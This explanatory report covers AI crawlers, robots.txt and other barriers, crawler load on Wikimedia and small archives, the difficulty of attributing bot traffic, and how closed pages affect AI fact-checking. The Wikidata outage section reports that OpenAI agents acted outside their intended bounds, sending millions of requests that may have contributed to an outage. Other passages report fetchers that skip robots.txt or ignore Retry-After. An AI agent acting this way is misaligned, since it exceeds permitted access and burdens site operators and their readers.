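# AI crawlers, paywalls and the shrinking open web: consequences for AI fact-checking and independent audits

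## How programs read the web and how AI fact-checkers use what they fetch

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s. AI companies now run them too, partly to collect text for training models and partly to find pages that a chatbot can cite. Many publishers, wikis and forums have responded by closing their pages to these programs. Their barriers also block web archives, software that checks claims against sources, and tools that outside researchers use to examine AI systems, though most site owners never had such uses in mind.

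For most of the web's history, site owners let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent readers back. Google still encourages site owners to make their sites easy to crawl so that people discover their pages more readily and Google features them. Much of the present dispute arises because a chatbot that answers from a page may never send the reader to it.

### How a crawler asks for a page

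A crawler fetches a page much as a browser does. It sends the site's server a request containing the page's address and a line of text, called the user agent, that names the program. GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training text, sends a user agent that looks mostly like a browser's, with "GPTBot/1.4" and a link to an explanatory page near the end. Any other program could send the same text, so OpenAI publishes the network addresses its crawlers use to let sites check whether a visitor using that name comes from OpenAI.

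Before it fetches anything else, a well-behaved crawler asks for a public text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. Martijn Koster devised this method in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, later wrote it up as a formal internet standard. A working file can be four lines long:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first two lines are a group of rules for GPTBot. The path "/" matches the beginning of every address on the site, so GPTBot may fetch nothing except robots.txt itself. The last two lines apply to every crawler that has no group of its own. ClaudeBot, the training crawler of the AI company Anthropic, is one of these, so it may read everything outside the drafts folder.

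A crawler with its own group ignores the starred group. If the owner narrowed the second line to "Disallow: /archive/", GPTBot could read the drafts, because the rule about drafts does not apply to it. Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path applies, so adding "Allow: /drafts/press/" at the end of the file would reopen that subfolder to ClaudeBot and leave the rest of the drafts closed.

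Under the standard, a crawler may fetch anything that a site's robots.txt file does not forbid. If the server answers the request for the file with "not found", or any other code from 400 to 499, the crawler may fetch the whole site. The crawler must assume that everything is off limits if the server returns an error from 500 to 599. If that error lasts for a long time (the standard suggests 30 days), the crawler may treat the file as missing. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file for up to a day, so a new rule can take that long to work. Each subdomain needs its own file.

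The rules in robots.txt work only if the crawler cooperates. The server does not check the file when it receives a request for a page, so a program that skips the file gets the page like any browser. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that a site that needs to control access should use something like a password. They also point out that the file is public, so anyone can learn from the line about drafts that a drafts folder exists.

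### Training crawlers, search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers

The larger AI companies use separately named programs to gather training text, build a search index and open pages for users. OpenAI, for example, has one for each purpose.

GPTBot is a training crawler. A site that disallows it tells OpenAI not to use its content to train foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. OAI-SearchBot is a search crawler, which finds pages that ChatGPT's search feature can show. According to OpenAI, a site that disallows OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, but can still appear as a navigational link. ChatGPT-User is a user-triggered fetcher, which opens a page when a user's question calls for it and does not crawl in bulk.

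Anthropic divides its crawlers the same way, with ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for live requests. It says that a site's refusal of ClaudeBot covers future material, without promising anything about pages it collected earlier. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sorts fourteen AI crawler names this way, with seven for training, four for user requests and three for search.

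Operators disagree about whether robots.txt applies to user-triggered fetchers. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person started the request. Its documentation had put ChatGPT-User under robots.txt until December 9, 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Google writes that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file for the same reason. Anthropic's three programs all follow robots.txt, and a site that disallows Claude-User prevents Claude from retrieving its pages in response to a question. A publisher who writes the same rule against Claude-User and ChatGPT-User can therefore count on it to stop only Claude-User.

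Separate crawler names let a site refuse training and still allow search, which many publishers say they want. But when a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the name in a server log doesn't establish whether the text was used for training, search or both. Keeping up with all the names is also tedious. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced support for a shared robots.txt signal on training, which works alongside the rules for individual crawlers.

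### Common Crawl and Google-Extended

Two names that turn up in almost every robots.txt file about AI do not fit this scheme neatly.

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that publishes a large free copy of the crawlable web. It says its crawler, CCBot, follows robots.txt and limits how fast it sends requests to any one server. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that CCBot gathered 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in one two-week crawl. The release also includes the robots.txt files CCBot collected, which are useful for counting sites that block crawlers.

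No AI company runs CCBot, but AI companies make heavy use of the pages it collects for Common Crawl. A Mozilla audit cited by Search Engine Journal found that 64% of the language models released between 2019 and 2023 had trained on Common Crawl data in some form. A site that refuses GPTBot but not CCBot therefore leaves its pages in an archive that any developer can download. Refusing CCBot, however, keeps those pages from everyone who uses the archive, including academic researchers. The BBC refuses CCBot, and the July 2026 crawl holds three records from bbc.com.

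Google-Extended is a setting that a site can use in its robots.txt file, not a crawler. Google's ordinary crawlers, chiefly Googlebot, fetch the pages, and no program sends requests under the name Google-Extended. A site that disallows Google-Extended tells Google not to use its pages to train the Gemini models or to ground answers in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building AI applications. Grounding means giving a model retrieved text on which to base its answer.

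Google-Extended makes no requests of its own, so it never appears in a server log and a firewall cannot block it by name. The setting also covers less than many site owners assume. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it does not affect AI Overviews, the generated answers with listed sources that Google shows above its search results. It does not cover AI Mode, Google's conversational search, either. Google is testing a separate switch for generative features in Search with a subset of site owners. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, a site that uses this switch to opt out gets no links or visitors from those features, and the choice has no effect on training.

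### Three kinds of closure

A declared restriction is a request, in robots.txt or a similar signal, that crawlers stay away. It stops only crawlers whose operators choose to honour it.

In an active block, the server, or a network service in front of it, refuses to deliver the page. OpenAI warns advertisers that its crawlers usually have to get past robots.txt and then bot protection from companies such as Cloudflare or Akamai. A firewall can turn away a crawler that robots.txt allows. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, requested news sites' pages under the names of AI crawlers and found that the refusals they met depended purely on the name in the user agent, so a program that gave a browser's name would have got through. Other services also check the visitor's network address and behaviour, or set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs.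 These services can block an archive's crawler or a researcher's script as easily as GPTBot.

The two layers can also work against each other. A firewall that blocks all of a crawler's requests also blocks its request for robots.txt, usually with code 403. Under the standard, a 403 counts as a missing file, which means the crawler is allowed to access the site. Mehri and colleagues requested robots.txt from 600 company websites. Seven answered with 401, 403 or 429, and the researchers had to count those sites as open under the standard. Anthropic similarly tells site owners that blocking its network addresses may not work as a lasting opt-out, because the block keeps its programs from reading robots.txt.

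A login or a paywall blocks anyone who hasn't signed in or paid, including human readers and crawlers of every kind. Some publishers make an exception for a search engine's crawler and let it read the full article so that the article turns up in search results, but a reader who clicks on the result still has to sign in or pay.

| Closure | Training and search crawlers | User-triggered fetchers | People using a browser |
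|---|---|---|---|
| Declared restriction | Stops those that obey it | Stops Claude-User; may not stop ChatGPT-User; Google's generally ignore it | No effect |
| Active block | Stops those it recognises | Stops those it recognises | Little effect beyond an occasional CAPTCHA |
| Login or paywall | Stops them unless the site makes an exception | Stops them unless they have access to an account | Stops anyone who has not signed in or paid |

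### From a claim to a verdict

Retrieval-grounded verification means fetching sources and judging a claim against them. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built such a system and explain it in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* with the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France." Confirming it takes three passages. One records that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. They might come from the company's history page, a newspaper profile and an online atlas.

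In the simplest version, the search query is the claim itself. The system searches its collection by words, favouring passages that share distinctive terms with the claim, and by meaning, comparing numerical representations of the texts. It then merges the two ranked lists by giving each passage 1/(60 + r) for every list it appears in, where r is its rank counted from zero. A passage in tenth place on both lists scores 2/69, or about 0.029, so it ranks above a passage that is first on one list and missing from the other, which scores 1/60, or about 0.017. The search returns at most 40 candidates.

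The search may well miss the atlas, because its sentence about Alder shares only the word "France" with the claim. More elaborate versions of the system search again. After the first round, a language model uses the results to identify the missing fact, and the system sends a new query to find which country Alder is in. This only works if the first round returned the newspaper profile, because otherwise the system doesn't have the name Alder to search for.

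The system uses the candidates to build an evidence packet, the limited set of passages that the judging model will read. Pavlíček and colleagues allow at most eight passages, with up to 2,400 characters each and 16,000 in total, so only six full-length passages fit. They write the verdict as J(c, E), where c is the claim and E is the packet. The judge receives no evidence from pages outside E. Because space is limited, a newly found passage can push out one that the argument needed.

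The judge, another call to a language model, returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information. It records whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim, with a confidence score. Fixed rules then check the reply. One rule lets a "supported" verdict stand only if the judge marked at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more. The Acme claim should come out as "supported" with all three passages in the packet, and as "not enough information" without the profile.

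An empty verdict does not prove that a source was missing. The judge may return it despite good evidence, or a checking rule may overturn a correct answer. Pavlíček and colleagues saw both happen when the packet contained the complete evidence. It is therefore necessary to check the packet before blaming a closed page.

### Where a closed page drops out

Pavlíček and colleagues searched fixed collections, where pages can't become inaccessible during a check. A fact-checker on the live web usually depends on two separate visits to a page, often by different programs and sometimes months apart.

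One visit happens when a search operator builds its index. If the newspaper turns away the search crawler, through robots.txt or with an active block, the profile of Mira never enters the index and no later query can find it. The fact-checker receives no error message, and its results look the same as if nobody had written the profile. Disallowing Google-Extended can produce the same gap even when Googlebot has fetched the profile and an ordinary Google search finds it. When Google grounds answers on Vertex AI, it leaves out pages that disallow Google-Extended, so a fact-checker built on that service would not see the profile.

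The other visit happens when the system opens a page live. Here the profile is in the index, and the system has its title, its address and perhaps a line or two of text. It sends a fetcher for the rest, and the newspaper's server refuses, or asks for a login. This failure at least leaves a trace, because the system knows which page it wanted and can report that it could not read it. Paywalls are more treacherous. The server often reports success and delivers a headline with two opening sentences, and a program that checks only the status code will put that fragment into the packet as if it were the article. (Some systems never open pages and judge from the text stored in the index. For them only the crawler's visit counts.)

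In either case, another candidate may take the free place in the packet. If that candidate is irrelevant, the judge will probably abstain. If it is an open fan page that wrongly gives Brussels as Mira's birthplace, the judge may return "refuted" and cite it.

Blocking only training crawlers causes neither failure. If the newspaper disallows only GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot can still index the profile and ChatGPT-User can still open it. The block changes how much information about Mira a future model retains from training, but this kind of fact-checker is supposed to work from the packet, not the model's memory.

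## Measuring the load that AI crawlers put on a site

Site owners who turn crawlers away often cite cost, which they can partly check in their server logs. A web server normally writes one line for each request, with the time, the visitor's network address, the page, the user agent, the response code and the number of bytes sent. Many servers can also record how long the response took and whether it came from a stored copy.

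Some requests take far more work to serve than others, so counting requests by user agent, the easiest way to analyse a log, can be badly misleading. A museum's home page may take almost no work to deliver, while a search of its whole catalogue can keep a database busy for seconds. An operator therefore has to find out which resource is running short, whether bandwidth, processor time, database time or staff hours, before working out who is using it up.

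### Why bulk reading is expensive

Large sites reduce the work of answering readers by using caches, which store finished copies of pages. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by Petrillo and Müller, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, serves about 25 billion page views a month from two main data centres and five caching centres. When someone opens an article, the request goes to a nearby centre. If that centre recently served the same article to another reader, it sends its stored copy. Otherwise the request goes on to a main data centre, which looks up the page and sends it back, and the caching centre keeps a copy for the next reader.

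Caching works well for human readers because they tend to read the same things. If a thousand people near one caching centre open the same article within an hour, and nobody edits it in that time, one request reaches the main data centre and the cache answers the other 999. If a crawler opens a thousand different, rarely read articles, all thousand requests may reach the main data centre. The copies this leaves in the cache are of little use because hardly anyone will request them.

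Wikis and code repositories are especially exposed to heavy crawler traffic because they keep every old version of a page or file and let visitors compare any two. An article with 100 versions has 4,950 possible comparisons. Almost no human reader opens any of them, but a crawler that follows every link it finds can spend days on the site.

### Wikimedia's figures

In April 2025, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, three members of the Wikimedia Foundation's staff, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used for downloading multimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed most of the growth to programs that scrape Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's library of 144 million images, videos and other files, to supply AI models. Most later discussions cite this account. The 50% figure covers only media downloads, but people who repeat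 it often leave that out, as Petrillo and Müller do in their slides.

Steady growth of this kind matters most when traffic surges. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage. But many visitors also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. A few of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues argue that Wikimedia should have been able to absorb the surge, but that scrapers had used up part of its spare capacity.

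The staff made their other finding during a migration between systems, when they noticed that only a fraction of the expensive traffic, the requests that reached the main data centres, ran JavaScript as a web browser would. They investigated and found that bots sent at least 65% of this traffic, although they made only about 35% of all page views.

These two percentages give a rough idea of how differently bots and people read. Take 1,000 page views and suppose that 100 of them are expensive. Bots made 350 of the views and 65 of the expensive ones, so 18.6% of bot views were expensive. People made 650 views and 35 expensive ones, or 5.4%. A bot's page view is thus about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive. The choice of 100 makes no difference, because it cancels out. If *e* is the bots' share of expensive traffic and *p* their share of page views, the ratio is

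(*e* / *p*) ÷ ((1 − *e*) / (1 − *p*))

This calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same set of requests, which is doubtful. Petrillo and Müller attribute the 65% to bots "using all available access points". That would include APIs, the interfaces Wikimedia provides for programs, and API requests are not page views. If much of the resource-intensive bot traffic goes through APIs, the true ratio for page views is lower than 3.4.

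The ratio also assumes that Wikimedia can tell bots from people, and small errors in doing so can change it considerably. If bots really made 45% of page views and still sent 65% of the expensive traffic, the ratio would fall to 2.3. If they made 35% of page views but sent 75% of the expensive traffic, which "at least 65%" allows, it would rise to 5.6. The ratio also treats every expensive request as equally costly, so converting it into a sum of money would require knowing what each kind of request costs to serve.

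Some Wikipedia editors thought the Foundation was partly to blame. HaeB, of the Wikipedia community's newspaper *The Signpost*, pointed out that Wikimedia offered no public bulk download of Commons files, so even a considerate user had to fetch them one by one. Mueller conceded that bulk copies might help researchers and developers, but said crawlers also scrape material that Wikimedia already offers in bulk. The problem was still there in April 2026, when the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) introduced its draft annual plan and wrote of "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" while page views were falling.

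### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Wikidata is Wikimedia's free database of facts, and anyone can use its Query Service to ask questions such as which towns have a museum founded before 1900. Caching does little to reduce the load on a service like this, because a stored answer helps only if somebody asks the same question again.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' public record of the incident, reports that "aggressive scrapers" began to hit the Query Service on 7 May 2026. The database behind the service slowed down and many users' queries timed out. A safety mechanism then made the overloaded database refuse requests, including those from Wikimedia's own program for copying new edits into it, so its answers went out of date. That delay set off another safeguard, which slowed requests to wikidata.org itself. Novaknown's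 *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), drawing on Wikimedia's incident report, says the outage lasted just under four days. At the worst point, half of all outside queries timed out, and six servers were answering with data more than 20 hours old.

On Friday 8 May the engineers limited the heaviest users they could identify from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all of Wikimedia's projects, but the outage continued through the weekend. On Monday, the fourth day, they read the Query Service's full logs and found a scraper they had missed in the sample. Once they limited that one too, timeouts returned to their usual level. A program that sends 1,280 queries leaves only about ten lines in such a sample, scattered among requests to every other Wikimedia site, and the number of lines doesn't measure how much work each query caused. Novaknown adds that the limits caught some legitimate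 users.

The engineers named no operator, but on 5 October 2026 the Foundation published a statement by Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, about AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. The statement followed a series of disclosures about OpenAI agents acting outside their intended bounds. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the passages on load. The agents crawled millions of pages, most of them on Wikidata and Commons. They also sent "millions of automated requests" to the APIs and "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to the Query Service. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" in May.

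OpenAI did not dispute the findings. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company appreciated them and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). According to the same report, Wikimedia said the agents' activity seemed to have "triggered" the disruption, which is stronger than the Foundation's own wording.

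The evidence supports little more than "may have contributed." Wikimedia has not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the sample missed. Hundreds of thousands of queries could overload the service or barely affect it, depending on how many arrived during those four days and how much work each required. The Query Service was also already in poor shape, and a sturdier service might have coped with the same traffic. Novaknown notes that the Query Service runs on Blazegraph, a database whose developers abandoned it in 2018, and that scrapers had already taken the service down completely in January.

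Identifying who was responsible also took staff time, which server bills don't include. Deckelmann expressed concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that her organisation's minimum demand is for AI companies to run systems that nonprofit site owners "can easily identify".

### Smaller sites

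Small institutions have fewer servers to spare and often nobody whose job is to monitor them. The Semantic Lab at Pratt Institute in New York keeps its research data in Wikibase, the open-source software behind Wikidata. *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (Miller, 2025) reports that the lab's server was receiving about a million requests a day by the end of September 2025. A large site could easily handle that load, which averages fewer than 12 requests a second. But the lab's server had two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, and many of the requests were for old versions of pages and comparisons between versions. Pages timed out, and the server leaked memory until someone restarted it.

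Miller saved about two weeks of logs before putting the site behind Cloudflare. Only 15% of the traffic came from bots that identified themselves. The busiest of these, GPTBot, fetched about 10,000 of the lab's data items and used 7 GB of bandwidth, an average of less than 50 kilobits a second. The rest of the traffic looked like ordinary browsers and came at 700 to 900 requests a minute, far more than a small research site could plausibly attract. Miller concluded that the self-identified bots were not the real problem.

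museum-digital (2025), a platform on which museums publish their collections, recorded a much steeper rise. It had typically received 10 to 30 requests a second a year earlier. By late November 2025 it was getting around 300, and by early December often between 500 and 700. The platform had just been through its least stable week in about four years. Its staff named scraping as one of two causes, so the instability doesn't measure the effect of scraping alone.

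The two kinds of trouble can be hard to tell apart even while they are happening. When the website of Wellcome Collection (2026), a museum and library in London, slowed down on 4 February 2026, its staff first found a faulty software release. Five minutes later they also found a spike of requests from Vietnam and extended a traffic limit to cover that country. The number of requests getting through was back to normal within a quarter of an hour. The incident log does not record who sent the requests from Vietnam. An existing limit of 2,500 requests in five minutes had not stopped the spike. If it counted each address separately, as such limits usually do, a hundred addresses could have sent 250,000 requests in that time without exceeding it.

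Open-source projects have the same problem with their development tools. Mueller and colleagues saw crawlers going through Wikimedia's code review site and bug tracker, where nearly every change to the software has its own page.

AI crawlers make some sites' statistics less reliable. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), which runs a United Nations platform for sharing data about crises, judges how much people use its data mainly by counting visits, and AI bots have made that count hard to trust. A library or archive that has to justify its budget by its readership would have the same problem.

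All of these accounts come from organisations that had enough trouble to write about it. They show that automated traffic can overwhelm a modest server, but not what share of libraries, museums or software projects it affects. Measuring that share would require surveying a defined group of sites, including those whose operators noticed nothing, and collecting figures from each site's logs.

### Working out who sent the traffic

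To identify traffic, operators usually start with the user agent, which is free to read and quite informative for companies that use it honestly. But a scraper that gives a browser's name is counted as human traffic, as most of Pratt's visitors apparently were, so a count by user agent will underestimate crawler traffic. It can also overestimate a particular company's traffic, because "Anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'", as Petrillo and Müller write, and the company may get the blame for a stranger's program.

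A site operator can expose such impostors by checking the network address against a company's published list, but this does little for traffic that doesn't claim to come from any company. The operator can still look up an address's country and network. This helped more when many scrapers ran on rented cloud servers, because few human readers browse from those.

Residential proxies have weakened that clue by routing requests through addresses that internet providers assign to their customers, so the requests appear to come from households. *The Threat of Residential Proxies* (Ristić, 2026) describes website scraping as a typical use. In January 2026, Google took down a proxy network run by the Chinese company IPIDEA, and *The Light Is Blinking Red* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the number of consumer devices affected in the millions. Owners may not know that their devices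 are being used this way. *Dr Strangebot*, an abstract on Wikimedia Phabricator for a talk to Wikimedia's developers, mentions a smart plug that generates 30 GB of internet traffic.

Scrapers can send requests through proxies on rented household connections, so a visitor's country is a poor guide to who is behind a request. More than half of the traffic to Pratt's server came from Brazil, and Miller inferred a large scraping operation there, but a scraper anywhere could have produced the same pattern by using Brazilian proxies. MediaWiki, Wikimedia's site for developers, warns that measures against this traffic can also affect legitimate users.

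A third method is to check whether the visitor runs the scripts on a page. Browsers do so automatically, while a simple crawler only downloads the page's text. Wikimedia first noticed the bots in its resource-intensive traffic this way. But a scraper can drive a real browser that runs every script, and some people switch scripts off. Archiving tools and researchers' programs often don't run them either. The test therefore separates browsers from simpler software fairly well, but it can't be used to tell what the software is for.

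Operators can also try to identify crawlers by their behaviour, but this failed for Wikimedia in May 2025. Its statistics for Brazil showed 1.5 billion page views by supposed humans, up from 275 million a year earlier. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), the engineers' record, attributes the error to the order of the filter's checks. The filter had a rule against visitors who opened more than 30 pages a minute, but it first accepted as human any visitor with fewer than ten page views in a given period. A program that opened nine pages in ten seconds, a rate of 54 a minute, therefore passed as human. It could then change its address and user agent and be counted as a new visitor. Addresses did not help identify the programs either, because 99% of the supposed human traffic from Brazil on 25 May came from outside cloud networks.

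The engineers found a better way to identify the bots, based on which pages they requested. People seldom compare old versions of an article, and several unconnected visitors very rarely do so for the same article within a short time. The engineers removed the traffic from addresses that fitted this pattern. This cut the supposed human traffic at the peak by about 85%, to a level close to normal, and cut traffic on 12 April, their baseline, by 3 to 4%. Some of the traffic removed from the baseline was probably from bots too, so the method seems to have misclassified few real readers. Wikimedia later deployed an improved filter and began to correct the figures for earlier months.

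The 3.4 ratio relies on the 35% share of page views that Mueller and colleagues published in April 2025, before Wikimedia repaired the filter. If that share came from the same filter, it was probably too low, and the true ratio is probably somewhat below 3.4.

### How often "AI crawler" is a guess

None of these methods shows what a visitor does with the pages. Companies scraped the web long before chatbots, to compare prices, study search rankings, copy content or look for security holes, and a badly written script can flood a server by accident. Wikimedia's engineers referred only to "scrapers" in May 2026, and Wellcome Collection's staff recorded little more than the country the traffic came from. Even Mueller and colleagues, who attribute most of the growth to AI, describe bots that collect training data "and other use cases".

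The case that AI is the main cause of the growth in scraping is circumstantial but reasonable. The growth coincided with the race to build large models, and the scrapers collect text and images in bulk with little regard for subject, as someone gathering training data would. Sometimes the evidence is stronger, as with Wikimedia's October statement, which drew on its own investigation and research by outside groups. OpenAI responded by working with Wikimedia on the details. Few small institutions could carry out such an investigation.

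Totals for the whole internet deserve more suspicion. The Centre for Humanitarian Data repeats a claim that internet traffic grew by 19% in 2025 while AI-bot and crawler traffic almost quadrupled. Hardly anyone can observe traffic on that scale except companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for many sites and also sell protection against bots. Their customers are not a random sample, because sites with bot problems have more reason to sign up. Outsiders generally cannot check how these companies identify requests from AI crawlers. If a company changes its rules and reclassifies "unknown" traffic as AI traffic, the change can also look like growth.

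A commercial interest does not make the numbers wrong, and the logs of Wikimedia, Pratt and museum-digital are broadly consistent with them. (Wikimedia also has a commercial interest, because it sells high-volume access to its content.) But those logs are much stronger evidence about automated traffic in general than about AI companies. A careful operator would attribute a request to an AI crawler only if it gives the crawler's name and comes from an address the crawler's owner has published, and would report other automated traffic as unidentified. At Pratt, requests that met both conditions could have made up at most 15% of the total, even if every bot that gave a name had belonged to an AI company.

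## Choosing a barrier against crawlers

Site owners close their pages for different reasons, and a barrier that helps with one problem may do nothing for another. An owner whose server keeps failing needs fewer requests, no matter who sends them. A publisher who objects to AI companies training on its work without payment wants to keep those companies out, even if they send only one request an hour.

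Wikis and code hosts mostly complain about server load, as Wikimedia does. News publishers complain more about lost visitors and unpaid use. In a July 2025 press release from Cloudflare, Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, looked forward to a time when AI companies "can no longer take anything they want for free". Some forums also have data sales to protect. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI since 2024, and buyers have less reason to pay if they can copy the same posts from the site.

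### Pages taken and visitors returned

Cloudflare publishes the ratio of pages each large AI company's crawlers request to visits its products send back. According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), the ratio in mid-2026 was about 5 for Google, about 190 for the AI search company Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and below 2,000 for Anthropic. If each company fetched 10,000 pages from a newspaper at these rates, Google would send it about 2,000 visits, Perplexity about 53, OpenAI a dozen or so and Anthropic at least five.

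These figures change a great deal over time. Anthropic's ratio was 286,000 in January 2025, 38,000 that July and about 4,600 in late June 2026. Anthropic was splitting its traffic among separately named programs during the latest fall, so some of the drop may reflect a change in counting. The ratio also overstates the imbalance when people follow links from a phone app, because those visits often carry no record of their source. A high ratio can mean that a company crawls heavily or just that it has few users who click links. Cloudflare, which publishes the figures, also sells barriers against crawlers.

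For most publishers, Google matters far more than any chatbot. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Chowdhury reports that they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary 1% of the time. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the gap, because Google may show them mostly for questions that produce few clicks anyway.

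Experiments avoid that problem by randomly choosing who sees an AI Overview. Meng Liu's *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) cites two experiments, which both found that an overview cuts clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where it appears. By mid-2026, overviews appeared on about 43% of US searches. If those searches would otherwise have brought as many clicks as the rest, websites lost about 17% of their clicks from Google (0.43 × 0.40). The loss was smaller if people with quick questions seldom clicked anyway. Websites recover few of these clicks by being cited in the overviews. Researchers who ran an AI Overview experiment wrote in ProMarket, an economics publication, that links inside the overviews brought about 8% of all clicks.

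Blocking AI crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot doesn't bring these readers back, because Google builds AI Overviews from its ordinary search index. Until 2026, a publisher could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or giving up the descriptions under its search results. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, told the UK competition regulator that leaving was "not commercially viable".

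### Robots.txt and who obeys it

A rule in robots.txt is the mildest barrier and is free to publish, but the site owner has to know the file exists. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of it. Three quarters said they would like to block AI crawlers. Yet of 293 artists whose sites ran on Squarespace, a website builder with a one-click setting for this, only 17% had turned it on.

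A rule that disallows all crawlers turns away well-run archives and research programs as well, because they obey it.

Liu and colleagues set up two websites to test which crawlers obey robots.txt. One site's file disallowed all crawlers with a single wildcard rule, and the other's listed AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven followed the rules, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Applebot. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched robots.txt but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file.

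The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and stopped when it disallowed them. The team also tried about 5,000 apps by outside developers in ChatGPT's store and traced their visits to 23 fetchers. Only one fetcher consistently read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it.

The evidence that the large companies' crawlers behave well has two limits. Liu and colleagues listed 21 working AI crawlers, but 12 of them, including Perplexity's, never visited, so the experiment provides no evidence about those 12. The researchers also recognised crawlers by their names and addresses, so a crawler that pretended to be a browser would not have been counted. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite another study, which found that AI bots complied only moderately and that some of the violations came from programs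 using a false name.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, found different behaviour. Between September and November 2026, the researchers asked AI services questions about pages on two sites they ran. Each page address carried a tag for the service, so they could tell which company sent each request, regardless of the name it gave. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher and that of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, never requested the file during the test.

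Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. Their test sites disallowed nothing, so the test shows which programs read the file but not whether they would obey it. Still, a program that never reads the rules can hardly follow them unless another program passes them on. ChatGPT's fetcher obeyed robots.txt in November 2024 but no longer read it in autumn 2026, which fits OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to stop promising that the fetcher would obey it.

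Undeclared crawling is harder to establish because the visitor gives no company name to check. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher sends the user agent of an ordinary browser and usually makes six requests per question, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's make one. xAI's documentation does not say whether it follows robots.txt. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared programs to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its named crawler. Perplexity rejected the accusation, saying that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it and that opening a page to answer a user's question is not crawling. Better logs could settle whose traffic it was, but not whether opening a page for a user counts as crawling, which OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about.

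### Rate limits and blocks by name

A rate limit usually caps the number of requests from one network address in a given time. The server answers requests over the limit with status code 429, sometimes adding a Retry-After header that gives the time to wait. This suits a site owner whose only problem is server load. It does little for an owner who objects to copying, because a crawler that stays within the limit by sending one request a second can still read 86,400 pages a day.

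A limit on requests per address is hard to set. A university or mobile network may put thousands of people behind one address, and a limit strict enough to stop a scraper can block all of them. It also slows archives copying whole sites and researchers downloading large collections.

None of the services that Chen and colleagues tested waited for the time given in the Retry-After header. When the server reported a temporary internal error, Anthropic's fetcher made only one request, while OpenAI's sent three to eight, adding load to a server that was already failing. The researchers also found that services keep a record of failures, so a page that once returned an error may stay out of answers after the site has repaired it. A limit that an owner sets for one afternoon may therefore keep pages out of answers for longer.

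A site can block crawlers by user agent with a short list of names in the server's settings. Unlike a rule in robots.txt, the block stops a crawler such as Bytespider for as long as the crawler gives its real name. The owner has to keep the list up to date and can't use it to allow a crawler for one purpose but refuse it for another. Googlebot collects pages for both search and training, so a site that blocks it also leaves Google Search. To stay in search but refuse training, the site has to use Google-Extended instead.

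Many owners seem to use just one of the two methods. Among the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, Liu and colleagues found 1,433 that blocked two Anthropic crawlers by name, and only 35 of those also restricted them in robots.txt. Blocking by name can also stop harmless software. One of Cloudflare's ready-made rules blocked libwww-perl, a long-established library that anyone might use for a link checker or a small research script.

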